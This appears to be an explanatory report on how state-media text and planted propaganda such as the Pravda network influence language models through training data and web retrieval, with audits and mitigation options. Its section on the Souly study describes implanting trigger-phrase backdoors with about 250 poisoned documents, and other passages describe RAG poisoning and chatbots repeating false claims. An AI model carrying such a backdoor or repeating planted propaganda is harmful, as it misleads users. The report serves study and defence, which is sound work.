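Deduplication does not seem to remove most copies of a script that many newspapers printed. CulturaX still contained about five matching documents for every article in the two state collections, even though its developers had already deduplicated it. Some of those matches probably reflect set phrases rather than reprints.

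FineWeb2's method would probably also keep many of these documents. Suppose two web pages each have 400 five-word runs, and both contain the same 120-run passage from a script. They share 120 of 680 distinct runs, or about 18%. With FineWeb2's settings, the software has about a one in 76,000 chance of treating them as copies. It would almost certainly catch two exact reprints, but Waight and colleagues found that most matching documents shared only sections with the state articles.

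When deduplication does work, it can hide where a text came from. If a ministry's site and a company's blog carry the same article, the software may keep only the blog's copy. The state text then stays in the corpus but no longer counts as coming from a government site. Waight and colleagues mention this as a possible source of error in their website counts.

FineWeb2 repeats moderately copied documents, a practice called rehydration, which could then give the surviving copy of a script extra weight. This is an inference, since neither study measured the effect. Researchers could test it by using FineWeb2's copy counts to compare how often it repeats WorldStateMedia's pages and other news in the same language.

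### Traces in commercial models

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised state wording. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially characteristic of the two state collections, and about as many characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorised if the edits needed to turn it into the real ending were less than 40% of the text's length.

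The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the ordinary web phrases no more often. The state phrases were harder to predict on average than the ordinary ones, so predictability doesn't seem to explain the result. The models also reproduced some memorised text when tested with longer phrases and with randomly chosen short passages from widely printed scripts.

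The test gives good evidence that the models were trained on Chinese state wording, but it can't show which sources the wording came from. Several of the memorised phrases are party slogans, which could have come from a newspaper, a court's website or a student's essay. A 10% memorisation rate also doesn't mean that 10% of the Chinese training text came from the state, because the researchers chose phrases that were common and distinctive enough for a model to memorise.

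## How state media in training changes a model's answers

A model that can complete a Communist Party slogan won't necessarily speak well of the party. Waight and colleagues tested whether state media changes what models say about a government by training a small open model on state media, then comparing commercial models' answers across languages.

### Training a model on scripted news

The ideal experiment would train two large models from scratch on text that differed only in whether it included state media. That would cost too much, so Waight and colleagues instead gave extra pretraining to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media.

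The researchers trained three copies of the model on different Chinese text. One copy got newspaper articles based on central government scripts. Another got unscripted articles from the same pool of 46 official and commercial newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. These newspapers operate under state control, so comparing the first two copies shows the effect of the script and not of state control as a whole. The third copy got general web pages from CulturaX that shared little or no wording with known state articles.

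Each copy trained on 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400 passages. To enable the models to answer questions, they fine-tuned every version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. They then asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training made no difference, the retrained model's answer would be chosen about half the time.

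After 6,400 scripted passages, it won almost 80% of the time. Those passages contained at most 3.3 million tokens, whereas Llama 2's original pretraining used about two trillion. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China, but scripted news had the largest effect. The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 passages illustrate the difference:

| Extra training text | Answer, summarised from a translation |
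|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, it is a unitary system led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted newspaper articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government |
| Scripted newspaper articles | No, it is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

Individual answers don't always follow the average. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on unscripted articles said yes but added that candidates need government approval. The model trained on general web pages called the elections fair without reservation and described the electoral system as multi-party, although the Communist Party doesn't allow any other party to compete for power. The win rate also measures only how often an answer was more favourable,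 not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer on its own as positive or not, scripted news again had the largest effect.

The Chinese training text also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, and then Korean. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a web page from the same project, attributes this to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many Chinese characters. English answers about China also became somewhat more favourable, while answers about other countries changed much less. Developers concerned about Chinese state text therefore have to test Japanese answers as well.

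### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without state media and compare the results. But if a model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should make its Chinese answers more favourable to China than its English ones.

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 with human raters. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters saw both in the same language and couldn't tell which had been translated. The nine raters were fluent in Chinese and had grown up in China or studied its politics. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing.

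That second average includes some questions about other countries that leaned clearly towards the Chinese prompt and others that leaned towards the English one. The difference may depend on the country. In a larger test, which used AI judges and 828 questions about six countries, Chinese prompts often produced more favourable answers about China, Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Chinese state media probably covers friendly governments more kindly, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

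For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Waight and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size. This finding is tentative because it is based on only two models from each company, and none of their sizes have been published.

These percentages compare a model's answers only with its own answers in another language, so GPT-4o's Chinese answers can be more favourable to Beijing than its English ones and still be critical. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, the judge found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts.

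### Questions from real users

The questions researchers ask chatbots, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may not resemble what other people ask, so Waight and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their transcripts. They estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts, 46 asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and 29 asked for information or an opinion.

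The researchers then selected 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. Some of the prompts asked for essays, and a slant in those answers can end up in text that a student or employee passes on as their own.

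### Thirty-seven other countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 language-exclusive countries, from Sweden to Turkmenistan. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

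In countries where the press is less free, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. Waight and colleagues suggest that competition between news outlets may encourage more negative coverage.

The study measures press freedom, not the amount of state text in each language's training data, and the two don't always match. India, Türkiye and Vietnam are all in the index's worst category, but figures in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* imply that controlled outlets' websites supply about 3.1% of Turkish pages in FineWeb2, 2.0% of Vietnamese pages and only 0.02% of Hindi pages. The Hindi figure is probably too low, because India's state media is mainly radio and television, and website counts miss state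 wording on other sites. Still, researchers could test the theory more directly by comparing a model's slant in each language with the amount of state text in that language's training data.

The choice of questions is another weakness. The researchers asked GPT-4o to name each country's leading politicians, then wrote questions about up to two from the government and two from the opposition. GPT-4o named no opposition figures for Vietnam or Turkmenistan, so the questions about politicians there covered only those in government. The overall result held when the researchers analysed different types of question separately, which suggests that this imbalance doesn't explain it.

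The commercial models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues report on their project website that the results held when they repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study on models that were current when the article appeared in 2026. This replication is the team's own and is not part of the peer-reviewed article, so it is weaker evidence than one by another group would be.

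### What else could explain the pattern

People may write warmly about their own country without any instruction from the state. The training experiment partly supports this explanation, since even general Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to China. But ordinary patriotism doesn't explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than other newspaper articles on similar topics. The matching was loose, with topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may also have covered somewhat different events. The 37-country study found no gap in Norway and Denmark, where patriotism should have produced one too.

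English text may also be more critical of repressive governments than of free ones, which would produce the same gap without any state media. When Waight and colleagues replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, the pattern mostly held, although Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception with Chinese. They also asked the models about the United States and China in each national language. These answers generally didn't show the same link with press freedom, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything in certain languages.

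The effect of censorship is harder to separate from that of state-written text. A government that deletes criticism makes the remaining text more favourable to it, even if it publishes nothing itself. Waight and colleagues count both censorship and state publishing as state control of the media, so this difficulty doesn't contradict their main claim. But a developer who removes state articles from a corpus still won't recover the criticism that censors deleted.

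Post-training could also cause some of the difference between languages. If a company mainly uses English examples to teach its model to handle political questions, the English answers may change more than the Chinese ones. When Waight and colleagues translated Llama 2's instruction examples into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect on its Chinese answers. Post-training can also introduce its own slant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites work by Kai Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that even a small amount of ideologically biased instruction data changed a model's positions, including on other topics. Since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their post-training data, outsiders can't tell how much post-training contributes.

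Using AI judges is a smaller concern for the Chinese results, because the human raters found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues also had three people label a sample of answer pairs and used their majority votes to correct statistically for the AI judges' errors, which barely changed the estimates. In the 37-country study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave similar results when judging the Claude models' answers. But that study had no comparable panel of human raters, and GPT-4o did all the translation, so errors in languages such as Tajik could have gone unnoticed.

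The biggest uncertainty is how closely the Llama experiment resembles real pretraining. The researchers trained the model on the scripted news last, and text used late in training probably affects a model more. The extra text was also entirely scripted news, whereas state wording appears in only a small share of Chinese web text. Finally, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

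They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B and with fewer adjustable parameters, but in both checks the state text came at the end of training. A stronger test would spread scripted articles through the pretraining of a small model and compare it with one trained without them. O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology filter this way, so the experiment is feasible.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies settles the matter alone, but argue that state media control best explains all six. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to a government, but not how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from state text rather than ordinary Chinese writing or post-training.

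### Political content in other training data

Researchers can study the role of post-training more closely when a developer publishes the data from every stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models and samples of their mostly English training data. The developer of one of the models, OLMo 3, had also published its post-training data.

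They used AI classifiers to determine whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. For each policy, they calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

For example, a dataset with 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones would score 0.5. To measure the models' own positions, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They asked each model whether it agreed, varying the wording and repeating the questions until they had 2,160 answers per statement.

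The models' positions closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation for OLMo 3 was between 0.91 and 0.92 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. This fits the view that pretraining establishes a model's political positions and post-training mostly strengthens them. Ceron and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation between training data and models' positions on issues from US Supreme Court cases.

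Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on only eight policies, and the one for Pythia, the oldest model, was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets also took very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own, so the results can't show that it learned its positions from that data. Ceron and colleagues say that their findings don't establish causation.

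They also studied only English. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model's political positions in one language affects them in others. A company that corrects a model's answers in English might therefore also change its answers in Chinese, though the existing gap between its answers in the two languages suggests the effect is incomplete.

### When influence is likely to be strongest

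Waight and colleagues propose that an institution would influence a model most if it met three conditions. First, it would publish a large amount of one kind of content. Second, it would express its main ideas in consistent wording, which makes them easier for a model to learn. Third, it would publish in a language with little training text and few speakers abroad, so other sources would be less likely to contradict it.

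By these criteria, Turkmen is a greater concern than Swahili, because it has less text, a larger share of that text comes from controlled outlets, and most of its speakers live in one country.

Chinese has far more text than either language, yet the researchers still found a slant, so not all the conditions are necessary. The 37-country study can't show how much language exclusivity matters, because it included only countries that met that condition. A smaller study of official vaccination advice, covering 41 different vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, provides some evidence. Waight and colleagues concluded that institutions other than state media can also influence models, and that language exclusivity is an important part of how this happens.

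### Retrieving state media after training

Removing state articles from the training data doesn't stop a chatbot from finding them in a web search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests how retrieved state media affects models' answers about 251 disputed territories. The models had to choose which country each territory belongs to. They got each question in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory, so the question about Crimea came in English, Russian and Ukrainian.

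Before each answer, a search system retrieved the articles closest in meaning to the question. In some tests, it searched only state media from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In others, it searched state media from all the countries that claimed the territory. The researchers also compared outlets' English articles, which mostly address foreigners, with their articles in national languages. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and left newer models to later work.

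The models' answers differed more between languages when the search returned state media from one country than when it returned state media from all the claimants. The effect was strongest when that one country's articles were in English. The researchers measured how often answers in each language agreed with Wikipedia about who controls the territory. With English articles from one country, answers from Llama 3.1 and Command-R agreed more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Either the English articles are more partisan or English text influences the models more easily, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

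When the search covered all the claimants, every model gave more consistent answers across languages. But agreement with Wikipedia was also lowest in this case, so mixing opposing accounts didn't make the answers more accurate by that measure. Retrieving state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings, made little difference in six and increased it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased agreement in seven of eight settings, but that comparison is partly circular because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

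Real search engines return a wider mix of sources than this experiment did, so the effect in a commercial chatbot may be smaller. It could still be substantial in a language where a few state outlets publish much of the news, especially if independent publishers block AI companies' crawlers. Unlike training, retrieval lets a chatbot show which article an answer came from, so a reader can see that the source is a government outlet.

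## Text planted online to influence models

Chinese newspapers print government scripts for Chinese readers, so any effect on chatbots is probably a by-product. Other publishers seem to put text online for crawlers to collect as training data or for search tools to retrieve. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, called this "LLM grooming" in a February 2025 report. It can be hard to tell from a chatbot's answer whether the influence was deliberate. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, points out that some falsehoods reach AI systems simply because many sites have copied them, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt those systems.

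### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, used to work for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government.

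The network began in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. About 40 sites publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 70 target the rest of Europe in languages that include Czech, Irish and Finnish. The Ukrainian Week puts the number of languages at 46. NORDIS, a Nordic group that studies disinformation, counts more than 180 domains.

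The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is extrapolated from an American Sunlight Project sample that averaged 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The sample left out some of the most active sites, so the real total may have been higher. Output may have fallen since. The German broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

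Few people read these sites. The network's main English site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The low readership is the main evidence that the articles are meant for machines, but it is circumstantial. The operators may have wanted human readers and failed to attract them, or they may be publishing large numbers of articles to impress whoever pays them. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs the network.

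### How often chatbots repeat its claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 English prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. The researchers gave each chatbot every prompt eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

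| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the gap between 33.55% and 5%, because a third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to obtain misinformation. The type of prompt also mattered in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a separate investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Almost a quarter of its malicious queries drew answers with Russian state-attributed sources, compared with just over 10% of its neutral ones, according to a summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*. Neutral questions can still draw false answers. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of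 Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, which happened only in a staged video, four of the ten chatbots said they had.

The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That seems overstated, since NewsGuard has a separate category for answers that debunk a claim. Companies also had several weeks to respond to NewsGuard's report before the second test.

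The second study collected 416 answers, but three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so repeating the 13 prompts added little evidence. The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Almost all 34 links to the network came from Copilot, which must therefore have cited it in close to a third of its 104 answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it rarely if ever cited the network.

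### Manipulation or missing sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the prompts about obscure stories, and none in answers about the widely debunked claims. The researchers reason that if the network had groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

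Their results fit this explanation, but the two accounts overlap, because someone who invents an event also creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered, at least until fact-checkers respond. Maristany de las Casas describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets them, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but they can't rule it out.

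Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

### Training or live search

A link in a chatbot's answer shows that the chatbot retrieved the page when it answered, but doesn't show whether the model was trained on it. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit appeared, which was too recent to have been in the model's pretraining data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

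The false answers without links to the network are harder to explain. About 151 of NewsGuard's 450 answers repeated a false claim, and at most 56 of those linked to the network, so at least 95 did not. The chatbot could have learned the claim in training, found it on another site or gone along with the question. Gemini's false answers in the second study raise the same problem. Researchers could narrow down the cause by repeating the questions with web search turned off and looking for the network's articles in an open corpus, but neither study did this.

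Later audits mostly concern retrieval as well:

- Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reported in 2025 that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the rise to live web search, because chatbots now answered questions that they had previously declined.
- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. These tests cover false claims from many sources, and the claims change, so the lower figure doesn't establish an improvement.
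- In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of five models on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of answers in English, French and German could help spread the propaganda and 52% rejected or rebutted it. OpenAI objected that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT.
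- In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving up content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

Demos calls the underlying tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes it as placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat the sites as reliable when searching.

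Web traffic is further evidence of retrieval. Between October and December 2025, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions, according to an analysis reported in 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. Claude supplied almost 10% of referrals to one Pravda site, but that may be a small number of people because the network's sites have few visitors.

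### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a very large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others conducted the study.

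Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining text. These were meant to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

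The researchers also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and in another experiment they poisoned the examples used in post-training. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested backdoors, not whether a model would adopt a false claim or a political opinion. The Centrum.cz article on the Pravda network misreads the study as showing that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. A backdoor's trigger phrase is rare, so little in the clean text trains the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about Ukraine competes with everything else the model has read about Ukraine. A propagandist also wants to change answers to ordinary questions, which a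 backdoor is designed to leave unchanged. Changing an opinion therefore probably takes far more text, though the study didn't test this.

The experiment by Waight and colleagues doesn't establish a minimum either, because they didn't look for the smallest amount of scripted news that would work.

### Why small languages may be more exposed

A given number of planted articles makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Latvian company Tilde's model for 34 European languages. Its training data had 77.5 billion unique tokens of Russian but only 0.3 billion of Irish, one of the languages in which the Pravda network publishes. If a crawler collected 10,000 planted articles of 500 tokens each in both languages, they would make up about 0.006% of the Russian text but about 1.7% of the Irish. The developers also trained on the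 Irish text more than twice, which would repeat any planted articles that had passed the filters.

Standard cleaning tools would probably miss many of these articles. Deduplication, for example, can't match an Irish translation to its Russian original. A small language also has fewer news sites to contradict a false claim and fewer people to review the corpus.

This argument is an inference from how corpora work, and there is little direct evidence for it. None of the audits above counted the network's pages in a training corpus. The closest evidence comes from Wikipedia, which developers rely on heavily for small languages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 28 links to Pravda sites on the Bashkir Wikipedia and 25 on the Tatar Wikipedia, both in minority languages of Russia. Across all languages, most of the links pointed to the network's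 original Crimean news site. The links show that Wikipedia contributors used the network as a source, but not that anyone planned to influence a model.

Centrum.cz describes a case that fits the missing-sources explanation. When a journalist from the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT about two pro-Kremlin figures in Estonia, the chatbot repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency. This is one journalist's experience with retrieval, on local subjects that few foreign outlets cover.

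However, a large corpus doesn't guarantee protection. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. More than half the time in Russian and Chinese, which both have a great deal of web text, the chatbots either repeated a false claim or gave no answer. A small corpus also doesn't necessarily make a backdoor easier to implant, if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

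### What a data team can do

Provenance records help a team remove planted text after somebody has exposed its source. For each document, the team would keep the web address, the collection date and the addresses of any copies that deduplication removed. Viginum identified the Pravda network in February 2024, almost two years after it began, so older crawls may contain its pages. With these records, a developer can find those pages and leave them out of the next model's training data. But the records don't link a planted article to its translations or to Wikipedia pages that use it as a source. Developers who build on other people's corpora also depend on what those people recorded.

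A team can also look for coordinated sites before anyone publishes a list. Warning signs include shared ownership or page templates, very high output with few readers, and the same stories appearing at nearly the same time in many languages. The team could find translated copies by comparing the documents' embeddings instead of their exact words. But legitimate news agencies also supply identical stories to hundreds of sites, so someone has to check what the software flags. Operators can also change their templates and register new domains. NewsGuard warns that blocking every known Pravda site would still leave the original state media articles and any new domains.

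Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian material in their Russian text after applying blocklists of sites linked to propaganda. They then used software to sort the documents into 200 groups based on which words tended to occur together, and deleted groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method can catch planted articles from unknown sites, but because it filters documents by subject rather than accuracy, it would also delete independent Russian journalism about the war and much of what gay Russians write about their own lives. That could create new data voids on the subjects propagandists write about most. Because the developers applied it only to Russian, it wouldn't catch the network's articles in Latvian or Polish. They tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions,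 so their results don't show whether it became less likely to repeat propaganda.

Speakers of a language can catch what software misses, such as clumsy machine translation or a supposedly local news site that residents don't recognize. A developer could ask them to review a sample from each language's newest sites and those that publish the most, where planted text is most likely to stand out. Reviewers will find it harder to judge an obscure claim about a laboratory or a stolen sum of money, because they may have no reliable source to check it against. They are also unlikely to spot a backdoor, which takes only a few hundred documents among millions.

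Most of the clear evidence from the audits concerns live search, so the data team also has to share its findings with whoever decides which sites the chatbot can search.

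## Excluding, down-weighting or keeping state-affiliated text

Few developers would want to keep an article that a propaganda network planted. State-affiliated outlets are a harder case because one site may publish football results, flood warnings and a government's account of a war, and because some languages have little other edited prose online. A developer can remove the text before pretraining, down-weight it or label its source during pretraining, or try to correct the model's answers afterwards.

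### Removing the text

The simplest method is to list the web addresses of state-affiliated outlets and drop every page from them. This takes little effort and works in any language, but in Chinese it would miss almost 88% of the documents in which Waight and colleagues found state wording. It would also remove a lot of ordinary text. Pages from China's government domain and a court website make up 1.65% of the simplified Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 41 times Wikipedia's share. They presumably include laws, court rulings and local notices.

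A developer can instead drop any document that matches the government's wording, whoever published it. This catches copies on company websites, but it requires a collection of government texts, and a broader collection catches more harmless pages. When Waight and colleagues used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of state television news, more pages about football and the weather matched. Even with their narrower collections, up to 24% of the documents on some political subjects matched, so this method could remove much of what a model would learn about Chinese politics.

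Removing matching text would probably reduce the slant but not eliminate it, because even general Chinese web pages with little state wording made Llama 2 somewhat more favourable to China.

A developer who keeps the text can't easily reverse that decision later. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to undo a particular influence after training without making the model worse.

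### What dropping controlled outlets would cost

The figures in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* make it possible to estimate how much text a developer would lose by dropping controlled outlets, which in that dataset include captured ones. State-affiliated outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, and controlled outlets account for 58.5% of that share, so the loss would be 17.8% × 58.5% = 10.4%. The same calculation gives these results for other languages:

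| Language | Share of pages lost (%) | Pages lost | Share lost if unrated outlets go too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4 | 17,300 | 17.8 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 6.7 | 39,200 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 5.8 | 92,000 | 5.8 |
| Turkmen | 5.2 | 12,400 | 8.3 |
| Belarusian | 4.7 | 98,100 | 7.7 |
| Zulu | 4.5 | 5,700 | 4.5 |
| Russian | 0.9 | 6.6 million | 1.0 |
| Hausa | 0.2 | 1,100 | 0.2 |

The last column matters for Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, where more than a third of the state media pages come from outlets with no rating. A cautious developer who also dropped those outlets would lose up to 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

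Excluding all state-affiliated media would affect different languages than excluding only the outlets that aren't independent. Hausa would lose 7.0% of its pages instead of 0.2%, and Scottish Gaelic would lose 6.4% instead of none, because independent public broadcasters supply nearly all of the state-affiliated text in both languages.

These figures are shares of pages, so the share of words lost could be larger or smaller. It is also unclear how much the loss would reduce a model's performance. Discarding most of the documents labelled as Swahili improved FineWeb2's Swahili model, but many of those documents were probably noise, whereas state outlets mostly publish edited prose.

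The loss can be much greater in a corpus built from a few sites. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a corpus in Cham, Khmer and Tay–Nung, minority languages in Vietnam. Two sites run by the national broadcaster, Voice of Vietnam, supply almost 82% of it. Without them, the corpus would be mostly articles from one newspaper in Can Tho.

### Whose Uyghur pages would disappear

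The Uyghur figure may include outlets that give opposite accounts of Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. The dataset's published tables don't show which countries supply each language's pages. The 2025 labels count Radio Free Asia as controlled, so the rule might remove its articles along with those of Chinese outlets. Defense One (2025) describes Radio Free Asia as a source of uncensored news in Uyghur and Tibetan on subjects that China often censors.

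Radio Free Asia's Uyghur pages may not be in the count, because the published excerpt from the list of sites gives only the address of its English section. Unrated outlets account for another 12,300 Uyghur pages. Some of these may come from Türkiye or Kazakhstan, which both have Uyghur communities and many unrated non-English pages in the dataset, but that is a guess.

The Turkmen figures show why an outlet's country matters. Controlled outlets supply about 12,400 Turkmen pages, but Turkmenistan's own outlets have only about 9,000 non-English pages in total, so at least a fifth of the controlled Turkmen text must come from outlets in other countries.

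The Hausa estimate is probably too low if a developer wants to drop every Voice of America site. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) collected the broadcaster's public-domain news from 51 websites in 44 languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Tigrinya. The published excerpt from WorldStateMedia's list has only the main Voice of America address, so the dataset may have missed most of those sites. Dropping them would remove some of the few news articles in small languages that anyone can reuse freely.

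Replacing lost Uyghur text would be difficult. *MC²* (2023), a corpus of minority languages in China, notes that few Uyghur websites exist, so its developers crawled them one by one, collecting 1.1 gigabytes of text. Even research datasets use official sources. *CMHG* (2025), a dataset for training models to write headlines, took Uyghur text from sites including those of the Xinjiang government and *Xinjiang Daily*. One supplement is Tracey, Strassel and colleagues' *LORELEI Uyghur Incident Language Pack* (2024), a licensed collection that includes forum posts, blogs and religious texts as well as news.

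### Reducing the text's weight

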